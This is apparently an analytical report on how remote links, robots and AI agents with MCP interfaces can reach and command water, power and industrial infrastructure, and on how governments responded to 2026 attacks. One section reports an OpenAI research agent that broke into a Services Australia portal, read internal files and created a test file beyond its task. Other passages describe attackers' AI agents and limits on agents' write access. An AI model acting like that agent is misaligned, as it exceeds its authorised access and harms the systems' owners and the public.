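Home batteries and solar inverters routinely take commands. In a California test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries delivered an average of 535 megawatts for two hours when their operators called on them, according to the consultancy Brattle. Since 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop solar systems to allow a remote switch-off, so that the grid operator can cut output when there is too much power. The grid has come to depend on these connections, so although an owner can disconnect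 one battery without consequence, a planner who counts on 535 megawatts cannot do the same with all of them.

Electricity networks have run most of their substations without permanent staff for decades, and a control room can open and close the breakers remotely. Water companies run many pumping stations the same way. These sites rely heavily on remote access because they are so scattered, but they are also the least monitored. In the 2025 SANS survey, only 18% of respondents said their threat detection fully or largely covered remote sites.

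Transport has fewer installations, but they show how far remote operation can go. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began handling traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport from a remote tower in 2015. London City Airport followed in 2021, with its controllers at Swanwick in Hampshire. Remote towers are mostly for monitoring. Cameras send pictures to the controllers, who talk to pilots by radio. The controllers can usually operate the airfield lights through the system, but they cannot use it to steer an aircraft. Software has more control on the mining company Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in Western Australia, where it sets the speed and applies the brakes of driverless trains supervised by staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

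In hospitals it is harder to separate equipment that software can only read from equipment it can command. A bedside monitor sends readings to a nurses' station. Software can typically change a networked infusion pump's dose limits over Wi-Fi, but a nurse still has to start the infusion. The building's ventilation and refrigeration equipment often accepts commands directly, but a count of "connected medical devices" would leave it out.

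### What a remote link saves

Between 2001 and 2006 Enel, Italy's largest electricity company, replaced about 30 million meters with ones it could read and switch on and off remotely. It put the cost at about €2.1 billion, or €70 a meter, and the savings at about €500 million a year, from fewer visits, less theft and quicker changes of contract. At those figures the project paid for itself in a little over four years. These are the company's own estimates, but other utilities found them persuasive enough to copy the idea.

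Rio Tinto reduced the driving its staff had to do by automating its railway. Train drivers used to change over partway through a trip, and the company has said that it drove them nearly 1.5 million kilometres a year to and from their trains. It spent about $940 million on the automation. Few water utilities could spend that much, but they have a smaller version of the same problem whenever a technician drives for an hour to look at a gauge.

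A small site needs only a modem and a data plan. Suppose the modem costs $600 to buy and install, the data plan costs $15 a month, and a visit costs $100 in wages and fuel. Over ten years the link costs $2,400, so it breaks even if it avoids 24 visits, or fewer than three a year. An operator who used to inspect the site weekly would recover the money in about half a year.

These invented prices leave out the cost of securing the link, which operators struggle to cover. When SANS asked in 2025 what stopped organisations from fully securing remote access, 60% named a lack of time, budget or staff. A small utility may well be able to afford the modem but not the gateway, which helps to explain why direct exposure persists.

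Staff shortages strengthen the case for connecting infrastructure. In the 2026 survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk, and Muncaster reports that 33% were deploying AI or automation to make up for missing staff. When a technician who knows ten sites by heart retires, setting up data feeds from those sites is, at least in theory, easier than finding another technician to take over.

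### Robots and tasks that had no electronics

A handwheel on a valve has no electronics, but software can turn it through a networked robot with a gripper stationed beside the valve. A robot that carries a camera past an old pressure dial makes the dial readable from a distance. Robots can therefore raise the share of infrastructure that software can reach without anyone replacing the existing equipment, even at sites that would otherwise count as purely manual.

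So far this has happened mainly in factories and warehouses. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and put the number in operation at 4.66 million. It also counted nearly 200,000 professional service robots sold that year, about half of them for transport and logistics. The sales figures count shipments, and the number in operation depends partly on the IFR's assumption that an industrial robot works for 12 years and then leaves service. A robot on a factory network may not be reachable from outside the factory.

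Warehouses routinely use robots to handle goods. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, along with new routing software that it expected to make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient.

Work inside infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where radiation keeps people out of the damaged reactors, the plant's owner used a remotely operated telescopic device to retrieve a first sample of melted fuel in November 2024. The sample weighed about 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes in the reactors. The operation started late because workers had assembled the device's pipes in the wrong order, and then its cameras failed. Fukushima is an extreme case, and a robot that photographs gauges in a substation has an easier job. But the retrieval was a trial, and it needed a large crew to support one machine.

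Up to 2036, robotic inspection seems likely to spread well before robotic valve turning, because a robot can recheck a gauge it misread but may flood a street if it turns the wrong valve. If so, robots will mostly add to the equipment that software can read, and only slowly to the equipment it can control.

### Equipment that lasts for decades

Christopher notes that many OT systems have life cycles measured "in decades, not years". If controllers or pumps last 20 years and owners replace an equal share each year, half are replaced in a decade. If they last 30 years, only a third are.

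The hypothetical region of 1,000 stations began with 30% of them connected. If equipment lasts 25 years, operators would replace it at 40% of stations in ten years and leave the other 60% unchanged, whatever their policy on connecting new equipment. The reachable share would rise to 58% if they connected every replacement and fall to 18% if they connected none.

Retrofits can break this limit, though they add connections more easily than they remove them. A technician can attach a cellular modem to a 20-year-old controller in an afternoon. Unplugging the modem takes even less time, but by then the utility may have cut the crew that used to drive round the sites, and it must hire and train people before it can manage without the link.

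Old equipment also makes connections harder to protect. Of the 2025 respondents, 46% said incompatibility with legacy systems had kept them from fully securing remote access. In 2024, about one in twenty respondents still used dial-up modems.

Dependence on suppliers slows withdrawal further. In the 2026 survey, 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and Zorz reports that only 10% could carry on indefinitely. Vendors increasingly deliver support through portals and cloud dashboards. An operator that wants to close those links has to persuade its vendor to send engineers instead, or wait until the equipment wears out and buy from a vendor that will.

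## AI agents: new interfaces, trials, incidents and public opposition

Since 2025, several vendors whose portals and dashboards connect plants to the outside have also released or announced interfaces for AI agents. These let an agent read a plant's data and, in some products, change its settings. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 as a common format for connecting language models to other software.

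### From a typed sentence to a pump

WinCC OA is control-room software for tunnels, water networks and power grids. Its maker, the Siemens subsidiary ETM professional control, supplies an MCP server, a program that lets AI assistants use the software's functions. The sample requests in ETM's *WinCC OA MCP Server* include one to set pump P-101 to 50%.

Suppose an engineer types that instruction into an assistant on her computer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the assistant's application the host. The host runs a client that communicates with the server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool reads plant values and another writes them.

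The language model, which often runs in a distant data centre, receives the engineer's sentence along with this list. It picks the writing tool and fills in the pump's set point and the value 50. The client sends this choice to the server as a short structured message, with an access token that works like a password. The server checks the token and sends the value to WinCC OA, which passes it to the controller much as if an operator had entered it on the screen. The model then receives the result and can use it to choose the next step.

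Software has to translate the request into terms that old equipment can process. In an example from Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, "Stop motor 3" is converted into a set of explicit controller addresses and sent over a protocol the plant already uses. The model may never receive those addresses. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which only the server holds the machine's address and command format, so engineers can replace a machine without changing the agent.

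This design makes the server responsible for most of the safety. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents prototype servers for ten industrial protocols and tests three of them. The owner can disable writing altogether, and the server refuses invalid addresses. In 870 runs against simulated equipment, every normal request succeeded and every deliberately faulty one produced an error message that an agent could interpret. But the requests were scripted, so the runs tested the translation and not a model's judgement about what to ask for.

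One of the prototype's checks rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a Modbus register can hold. A pressure high enough to burst a pipe could easily fall inside that range, so each plant would still have to set limits for its own pumps and valves. Checking requests one at a time may also miss dangerous combinations. Closing a valve and starting the pump behind it can each be safe alone, but doing both could cause damage.

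### The same path with more users

An MCP server of this kind uses a connection that the control-room software already had, and adds no cable, modem or radio link. But it greatly reduces what a person or program must know to use that connection. To change a set point, an engineer used to need an account and some familiarity with the right screen, and a programmer needed to know the protocol. Now an agent that has never dealt with the plant can request a list of tools and start calling them.

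Demand for this comes partly from people who already have permission but can't find what they need. Inductive Automation sells Ignition, another control-room platform. In the discussion under its *MCP Module Early Access*, a contractor describes a factory that stores large amounts of data, but many of its engineers don't know which screen shows it or how to query the database. The factory wanted a text box where they could ask for it.

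Adding the new interface to a pumping station that engineers can already reach through a gateway does not change the share of infrastructure that software can reach. But if someone in an isolated control room installs an assistant that sends its conversations to a cloud model, the station becomes reachable, because software outside the plant is choosing commands inside it. This happens even though no port is open to the internet, and the operator may think of the connection as a chat window.

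Running the model on site avoids this. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Rockwell Automation to Advance Industrial Intelligence Through Edge-Based Generative AI* (2025) describes a small language model that runs on operator panels and local servers, including at air-gapped sites. Industrial AI can therefore grow without more outside connections, although cloud models are usually more capable and need less equipment on site.

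### What the vendors have released

The main products differ most in whether an agent can write.

ETM's minimal sample configuration includes the writing tool. The company warns that changes made through the tool affect connected industrial processes directly, and explains how to leave it out. Siemens also promotes an architecture that links plant equipment to commercial cloud models through the same server. It lists "controlled execution of operational commands" among the architecture's functions.

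Inductive Automation (2025) announced its own MCP module in September 2025. The early-access version came with no tools, so each site had to write its own and decide what an agent could do. The company offered no support for it and asked users to experiment. About 80% of respondents to its download survey wanted agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts and building operator screens. Analysing data and troubleshooting live equipment were almost as popular. One early user shared a set of tools but advised against using them in production.

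Independent developers have filled some of the gap. Socket's *ignition-mcp* page describes an unofficial server with 43 tools for Ignition. The server is read-only until its owner explicitly allows writing. It had 184 downloads a week, very few for a platform of Ignition's size.

AVEVA makes the PI System, which many utilities use to store years of sensor readings. In May 2026 the company said it would bring MCP to its on-premises and cloud products, but gave no date (AVEVA, 2026). *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure* (Afshari, 2026) describes a planned server that gives access to PI data, context and events. Utilities often keep a copy of this data outside the control network, and access to that copy doesn't let an agent control equipment such as valves.

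Rockwell Automation's agents are intended for engineering work. At the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, it planned to demonstrate, with Microsoft, agents that help to design a factory, write its control logic and test the result in simulation. An engineer could then load the logic onto a controller, which would run instructions that an agent wrote even if no agent could connect to it.

| Product | What an agent can do | Stage |
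|---|---|---|
| WinCC OA server, from ETM professional control | Read and write plant values, unless the owner removes the writing tools | Released |
| Ignition module, from Inductive Automation | Whatever tools the site creates | Early access, without support |
| Unofficial Ignition server, listed by Socket | Read by default, write if the owner allows it | Released, few downloads |
| PI System server, described by Afshari | Access stored data, context and events | On the roadmap in May 2026 |
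| Engineering agents, from Rockwell Automation | Help to design factories and write control logic | Planned for demonstration in April 2026 |

None of these companies reports how many plants have agents with write access. The products show that an operator can easily give an agent control of a pump, but they are weak evidence that many operators have done so.

### Trials on simulated and real equipment

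Köhle and colleagues tested language models as operators of a small simulated factory that places wooden blocks on plates, with six machines around a central conveyor belt. They gave agents nine production tasks and repeated each task ten times. They compared three ways of organising the work: one agent in charge of everything, several agents that negotiated with one another, and a coordinating agent that delegated to the rest.

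The single agent and the negotiating group each solved 93% of the tasks on average, failing in about six of 90 runs. The coordinating agent did better on one difficult task, in which a section of the conveyor stopped working but still reported success. In all ten runs, it detected that plates weren't moving and sent them round the other way, though it had no instructions for handling that fault. A conventional program could have done this only if an engineer had anticipated the fault.

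The agents had considerable help from ordinary software, which tracked where every plate was, told the agents before each decision, and hid any tool that made no physical sense at that moment. For example, an agent could not try to inspect a plate that was not in the inspection machine. This is a reasonable way to deal with commands that are harmful in combination, but someone has to build the equivalent for each plant. It also makes it hard to tell how much of the 93% is due to the language model. The team used a mid-sized open model, Gemma 4 31B, so a stronger one might well have failed less often.

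A factory that misplaces a block can remove it and start again, and the simulated factory had a machine for this. But six failures in 90 would be unacceptable for a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. Köhle and colleagues cite earlier projects in which language models controlled real machines, but those were also in manufacturing.

Other kinds of AI have run live equipment for years. In 2018 Google reported that a cloud-based system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and sent back new settings, which local controls checked against safety limits. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. In a later trial at two other buildings, its sister company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane saved about 9% and 13%. Such savings give owners a reason to let outside software send commands as well as read data.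 Cooling is a relatively low-risk first use because temperatures change slowly and staff can take back control.

### Counts of exposed AI tools

Censys found about 183,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, and over 294,000 nine months later. The number exposing Langflow, a program for building agents, grew by 169%, and the number exposing LiteLLM, which routes requests to different companies' models, grew by 97%.

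These figures count AI services, not the equipment that AI can control. They include a chatbot that a student leaves open on a rented server, but exclude an MCP server that controls a city's pumps if it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, as in ETM's sample setup. Censys counts exposed industrial control systems separately, and its published summary does not give the overlap between the two groups.

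The exposed tools can still put infrastructure at risk indirectly, because an intruder who takes over an agent may also get the stored credentials it needs to use other systems. Censys warns that breaking into a single LiteLLM installation can expose its owner's keys for every AI provider it uses. If a utility gave an agent a token for its control-room software and left the agent on the public internet, a scan for controllers would not detect the risk.

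### What governments advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries gave joint advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They ask operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether an established technology would do the job, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fallback.

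The agencies are firmest about physical safety decisions, such as whether to shut down a process before a tank ruptures. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because the models sometimes invent plausible but false information. They are less strict about ordinary control. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. A utility could follow this advice and still let an agent propose a new set point for an operator to approve.

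An engineer is much more in the loop when she types an instruction for one pump than when she asks an agent to keep the pressure steady overnight, but the server receives the same kind of message in both cases. Approval can also become a formality if the agent asks for it a hundred times a shift. Operators have little practice with this kind of supervision, since few require real-time approval even for a human engineer's remote session.

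The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no standing access back in. Some new OT devices have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, so the agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. They also say that systems that depend on AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Finally, they want logs to record an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

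Operators who followed all of this advice would let agents read data from much more of their equipment while adding little to what agents could command alone. But the advice is voluntary. Several companies that sell security or networking products took part in the process that produced it, along with the oil company BP and Australian infrastructure operators. CISA's November 2026 alert about attackers' agents does not revisit the advice.

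### Attackers' agents as a reason to disconnect

Attackers have adopted AI tools faster than most utilities have. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were preparing to attack Siemens controllers in the United States. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, Greig (2026) reports that the group used AI to write its attack software and found exposed devices through internet scanning services. The agencies called the group's activity an active threat, though what they described was mostly reconnaissance and preparation.

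By November agents were carrying out stages of attacks themselves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) says the agency has responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It does not say how many involved OT. A spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

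According to CISA, the agents use the same tactics and exploit the same vulnerabilities as before. But attackers can now work faster, against more organisations and by more routes. Britain's NCSC titled its own notice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which contributed to the CISA alert, issued an advisory on attackers' increasing use of automated and AI-enabled tools.

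Greater speed and scale alone can matter a great deal to a small utility. Suppose a skilled team could examine 20 exposed sites a week. It would need almost 130 years to examine the 134,000 control-system hosts that Censys counts, so most owners could expect it never to reach them. If agents let the team examine 2,000 a week, it would finish in about 15 months. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate why a town of 6,000 people can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack.

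CISA's first recommendation is to limit internet-facing assets, though it accepts other protections where an owner cannot remove one. It also suggests removing equipment that the owner cannot patch promptly. This is hard to follow for infrastructure, where much of the equipment is too old to patch at all. The suggestion may be the strongest argument AI has added for disconnecting old controllers, but most owners will probably put them behind a gateway instead.

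Gateways protect less well against AI agents than against hackers who only scan for open devices, because an agent that can try many routes with little effort may also test the office network, a contractor's account or the gateway itself. Operators who take this risk seriously have more reason to prepare to isolate their systems on demand. The alert is too recent for anyone to have measured whether they are doing so.

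### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia has received far more political attention than any industrial trial. On 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files.

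OpenAI told the agency that its agent had not needed a private account or password. The company said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

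The portal publishes statistics and doesn't pay claims or run hospital equipment. It was already on the public internet, and nobody had given the agent a special interface to it, so a rule against MCP servers in hospitals would not have prevented the breach. The agent broke into a government computer even though its task was innocent, which suggests that infrastructure operators cannot rely on the good intentions of whoever sends an agent. Limits on the operator's own server, such as not providing a write tool, hold whatever the agent is trying to do.

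The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Services Australia worked to repair and harden its systems. These measures put pressure on AI developers and aim to make public websites more secure, but they do not take government services offline.

### What opponents of AI object to

General polls about AI are weak evidence of whether the public wants agents kept away from infrastructure. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In an earlier Pew survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI. The question about doctors is closer to the subject, but a patient who dislikes an AI diagnosis might have no opinion about software that runs the hospital's ventilation.

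Much of the organised opposition is to things other than software's access to infrastructure. Residents who fight a new data centre mostly object to its noise, its use of water and power, or its effect on their bills. Stopping the data centre would not make the pumps at the local waterworks any less reachable by software.

Fear of job losses can limit software control of infrastructure more than most security guidance has. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment until 2030, which stops employers from handing some cranes over to software. Their union was defending jobs, and it might have accepted more automation in return for more job guarantees.

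The clearest attempts to shut out agents come from websites. Since July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, mainly to stop AI companies from copying their content. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding strong evidence that the agent entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's permission. Perplexity appealed.

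If other courts adopt that distinction, a bank or an electricity supplier could refuse a customer's agent even when the customer wants it to log in. Amazon's position is partly commercial, since it offers its own shopping agents. Payment companies have mostly chosen to allow agents, with restrictions. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme to let agents pay on a customer's behalf, with special credentials to identify the agents and limits on their spending.

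Lawmakers in the EU and Montana have taken a similar approach, assuming that operators will use AI to control infrastructure and attaching conditions to that use. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and requires a design that lets people oversee and stop it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to use computing, but it also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

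### Do defenders need connected AI too?

Security companies respond to calls for disconnection by arguing that human staff cannot keep up with automated attacks. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes 18 recommendations from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include security vendors. The recommendations include closer cooperation with AI developers and better protection for equipment that owners cannot patch. South Korea has eased its network separation rules, partly to allow AI-based defence.

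The argument is good for monitoring. CISA advises organisations to gather logs in one place and look for sudden bursts of activity, and software can read millions of log entries for a small utility that has nobody to do it. But monitoring only requires data to leave the plant. A utility could send it out through a data diode, which allows traffic in one direction only, and a model running on site would not need even that link.

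Defenders need an inbound path only if they want AI to respond by itself, for instance by blocking an account or cutting a connection within seconds. Even then, the AI could act on the gateway without having access to the pumps. CISA's advice for containing an attack still relies on people, whom organisations should authorise in advance to take tested actions. Defensive AI is therefore a reason to let software read more data from infrastructure, but it gives very little reason to let agents control it.

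So far the backlash has mainly added conditions to agents' access to infrastructure. Vendors have made write access optional, governments have asked for human approval, and Australia is preparing a law. Amazon's injunction ordered an agent out of a shop, not out of infrastructure. The dockworkers' contract prevented new automation but did not disconnect anything already running.

A serious accident could quickly lead operators to withdraw agents' access, which is much easier to remove than a remote link. An operator who loses confidence in agents can edit a configuration file in a minute to remove the tool that lets them send commands. The remote link would stay, so engineers would keep using it from home and the operator wouldn't need to hire anyone to drive to the pumping stations.

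## What governments required after attacks: isolation, manual operation and zero trust

In the summer of 2026, attackers targeted the remote links that AI agents would use. In July, intruders locked US water utilities out of their controllers, targeting two models, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. The first reports came on 27 July.

The new network addresses and passwords were harder to undo than to set. A control room polls each controller at a fixed address, so a controller with a new address disappears from the screen, and nobody can check a tank level or stop a pump remotely. Someone has to drive to the site, where the unknown password can stop a technician from reloading the program. CISA (2026) told utilities in its 30 July alert to keep a clean backup of each controller's program in case this happened to them.

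The FBI and EPA report that at least one organisation found altered controller programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. This is potentially worse than losing a controller, which a utility usually notices, because an altered program could run a pump wrongly long after the utility thinks it has recovered. The agencies also noticed that outside companies had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who worked out one customer's setup could reuse the method on another.

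According to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026), hackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well in Braham, Minnesota, a town of fewer than 2,000 people. Officials asked residents to conserve water until staff restored the system hours later. Some other utilities issued boil-water notices as a precaution, since a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

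The reported size of the attacks grew through August. On 10 August Willson reported attacks on at least 30 systems in 12 states. That was probably already too low, because the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, summarising an NBC News report of 31 July, put the number in Minnesota alone at more than 30. CISA's first national figure, reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), was more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted during July. That headline and SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* both refer to utilities instead of systems, but one utility can own several exposed systems, and attackers did not necessarily disable every system they targeted.

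CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with the flooding and pressure loss the FBI and EPA had listed a month earlier, unless CISA meant disruption across a region.

US agencies warned utilities in April about Iranian-linked attacks on internet-facing controllers. CISA (2026) and its partners updated their advisory on 22 July, five days before the first reports from water utilities. Some experts also linked the new attacks to Iran, but investigators had not publicly named a culprit by the end of July.

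The main official advice was to move controllers off the open internet and behind a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for approved users. CISA also recommended keeping a list of known laptops and allowing only those to connect. The FBI and EPA added a cheaper measure, which was to set the physical or software key switch that many controllers have to "run", blocking changes to the program. The controller is still reachable, but a remote intruder can't turn back a physical switch.

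### What the law required of water utilities

Before the attacks, federal law required US water utilities to consider cybersecurity but set no minimum standard for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a 2018 law requires every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including those to its computers, and prepare an emergency response plan. Each system must certify to EPA that it has done both, and review the work every five years.

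The assessment requirement exempts community systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. These make up about 81% of the 49,500 community systems, or some 40,000, but supply only 7% of the population on such systems. The assessment was voluntary for Braham. Aliquippa, with 6,600 customers, was large enough that it had to do one, but attackers still found its controller.

Many larger utilities did not comply either. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of the requirement. The agency's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which supply 26.6 million people.

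EPA had tried to go further in March 2023, when it issued a memorandum telling states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during the on-site inspections they already make of water systems every three years. Opponents, including Republican-led states and industry groups, argued in court that EPA had skipped the proper procedure and exceeded its powers. EPA withdrew the memorandum that October, a month before attackers disabled the controller at Aliquippa.

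The Water Cyber Shield Act would give EPA the authority it lacked. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 7 August 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026). EPA would set baseline standards that could vary with a system's size and risk. It would also inspect a representative sample of systems each year and order corrections. States could take over enforcement. The bill would also require publicly owned utilities, which are currently exempt, to report cyber incidents.

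The *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office lists $300 million each for drinking water and wastewater. Split equally, the drinking-water money would give each community water system about $6,000, though the bill gives priority to smaller systems and those at greater risk. That amount might pay for a gateway, but not for a new crew to run the stations by hand.

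None of the measures in the summary would ban remote connections or require a utility to operate without them. The bill's effect on the reachable share would depend on the standards that EPA later wrote with advice from a committee of water experts. Federal guidance accepts gateways, so the standards would most likely replace direct exposure with access through a gateway.

Republicans who lead the relevant committee prefer funding utilities to imposing mandates on them. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs it, told Willson that utilities lack the capacity to deal with cyber threats and need more resources. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reports that her committee unanimously approved a broader water bill in July. The bill would make cybersecurity eligible for several grants, including one worth $25 million a year, and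 create a grant programme for digital infrastructure. It is partly intended to protect water systems, but it would also make more of them reachable by software if utilities spend the digital infrastructure money on sensors and remote controls.

AWWA, the water utilities' association, wants an independent organisation to write the standards under EPA's supervision, an arrangement like the electricity industry's. The Congressional Research Service points out that the comparison is imperfect. A fault on the transmission grid can spread across several states, whereas most water systems are not connected to one another, so an attack usually stays local. The Service also warns that an agency collecting utilities' security assessments could create a single record of their weaknesses that hackers could steal.

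Volunteers have moved faster than Congress. A Water Watch Center, launched at the DEF CON hacker conference in August, is meant to protect utilities with few resources, according to SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill*. EPA also offers free technical help, but utilities don't have to use either service.

The attacks had not produced any new federal requirement for water utilities by late August, when the Congressional Research Service set out the options. Schiff might try to attach his bill to a larger one before the end of the year, his spokesperson said. Bills that this Congress has not passed will lapse in the first days of January 2027.

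### Preparing to disconnect

Federal agencies had started planning for something worse than the July attacks. On 5 May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative modelled on Australian advice from the year before. The agency asks operators to imagine a conflict in which phone networks, internet links and suppliers are unreliable and attackers already have some access to the control network. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this scenario reflects US intelligence warnings that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to keep other countries out of a war over Taiwan.

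On 28 July, the day after the first reports from water utilities, CISA (2026) published the detailed instructions with its Australian counterpart, the FBI and other partners. Suppose a utility that supplies 30,000 people from one treatment plant and 20 pumping stations decides to follow the instructions.

A water utility first lists the systems it needs to deliver water. The list includes the plant's controllers and operator screens but not the billing system. The utility then identifies the customers who most need the service, such as a hospital or a military base, and sets a minimum output. This step suits electricity better than water, because an energy company can choose to supply one customer before another. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, noted that water systems are not designed to work that way.

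Next the utility groups its equipment by importance and exposure to attack, and maps every connection in or out. ASD's ACSC lists the kinds to look for, including connections to office systems, the internet, cloud services and other utilities, and remote access by suppliers and contractors. For each connection, the utility records who owns it, what it carries and how long the service could run without it. The hypothetical utility might find a contractor's forgotten modem. CISA's July alert warned even well-run water utilities to look for such modems.

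The map shows where to cut the network, at places the guidance calls isolation points. The best kind is physical, with separate equipment on each side. Many networks use virtual LANs, which divide traffic by software settings while it still passes through the same switches. ASD's ACSC accepts these only as a temporary measure, because an attacker who takes over a switch can change its settings. Backup generators and cooling must also be on the protected side, or an intruder in the office network could turn off the plant's power even after it was isolated.

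The utility then has to replace any services the plant was getting from the other side. If plant staff log in through the company's central directory, for example, the plant needs its own. This is probably the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that operators will have to invest. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the agency published the guidance partly to influence spending plans that operators are already drawing up for the next several years.

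Finally, the utility writes a plan for closing the connections in stages, with a set trigger for each stage, and keeps a copy on paper. It should test all vital systems together, because testing one pumping station could miss something that all 20 depend on. After disconnecting, staff keep checking that no route has reopened.

CISA wants operators to be able to work this way for "weeks to months". Hutchison explains that her agency chose its three-month target to force hard decisions. A utility might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but not for three months. It would also compete with others for fuel, chemicals and repair staff. Its computers would miss security updates, and its staff would have to move files on USB sticks, the route that Stuxnet took.

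### An air gap only in an emergency

Hutchison confirmed to iTnews that the advice meant air gapping, but she was describing the last stage of an emergency plan, which she called "probably the last measure of resilience". The hypothetical utility's engineers and suppliers would still log in remotely on ordinary days, so all 20 stations would count as reachable before and after the crisis.

Some equipment would remain reachable by software even during isolation. Under the guidance, operators with widely scattered sites that have to keep using a phone company's network should treat it as hostile and encrypt everything they send over it. A control room cut off from the office, the internet and its suppliers could then still send commands to its pumping stations, including commands to start the pumps.

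The preparation may still remove a few connections permanently. A utility that maps its links will probably find some that nobody uses, and giving its plant a separate login directory closes a common route for intruders. But a tested way to disconnect makes it easier to justify staying connected the rest of the time, because managers can tell a worried board that they can cut every outside link within minutes.

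CI Fortify is voluntary. CISA has begun a pilot to assess how well a few operators could run in isolation, but layoffs and departures had badly reduced the regional offices that were meant to do much of the work. The Australian agency has no enforcement powers, and Hutchison said it was up to the Department of Home Affairs to decide what should become mandatory. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that the American advice could gain some legal force anyway, because courts, insurers and regulators may ask after a serious failure why a company did not follow it. The firm sells advice on this subject, but the argument is plausible.

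### Zero trust as a way to stay connected

While isolation plans cover emergencies, the April 2026 guide to zero trust from CISA and its partners covers normal operation, when systems are connected. It calls remote access "a major weakness" but acknowledges that operators of widely distributed infrastructure may need it.

Most zero-trust products are designed for modern equipment that can check identities itself. A 25-year-old controller typically executes any correctly formed command it receives. The guide therefore says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to industrial systems is neither reasonable nor feasible, and recommends putting the checks in front of the old equipment.

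At a station with such a controller, a remote engineer would connect through what the guide calls a jump host, the relay machine in the buffer zone. Her permission to make changes might start with the job and expire an hour later, and the jump host would send a record of the session to a system outside the control network. The controller itself would still accept commands without authentication, as it would have in 2001.

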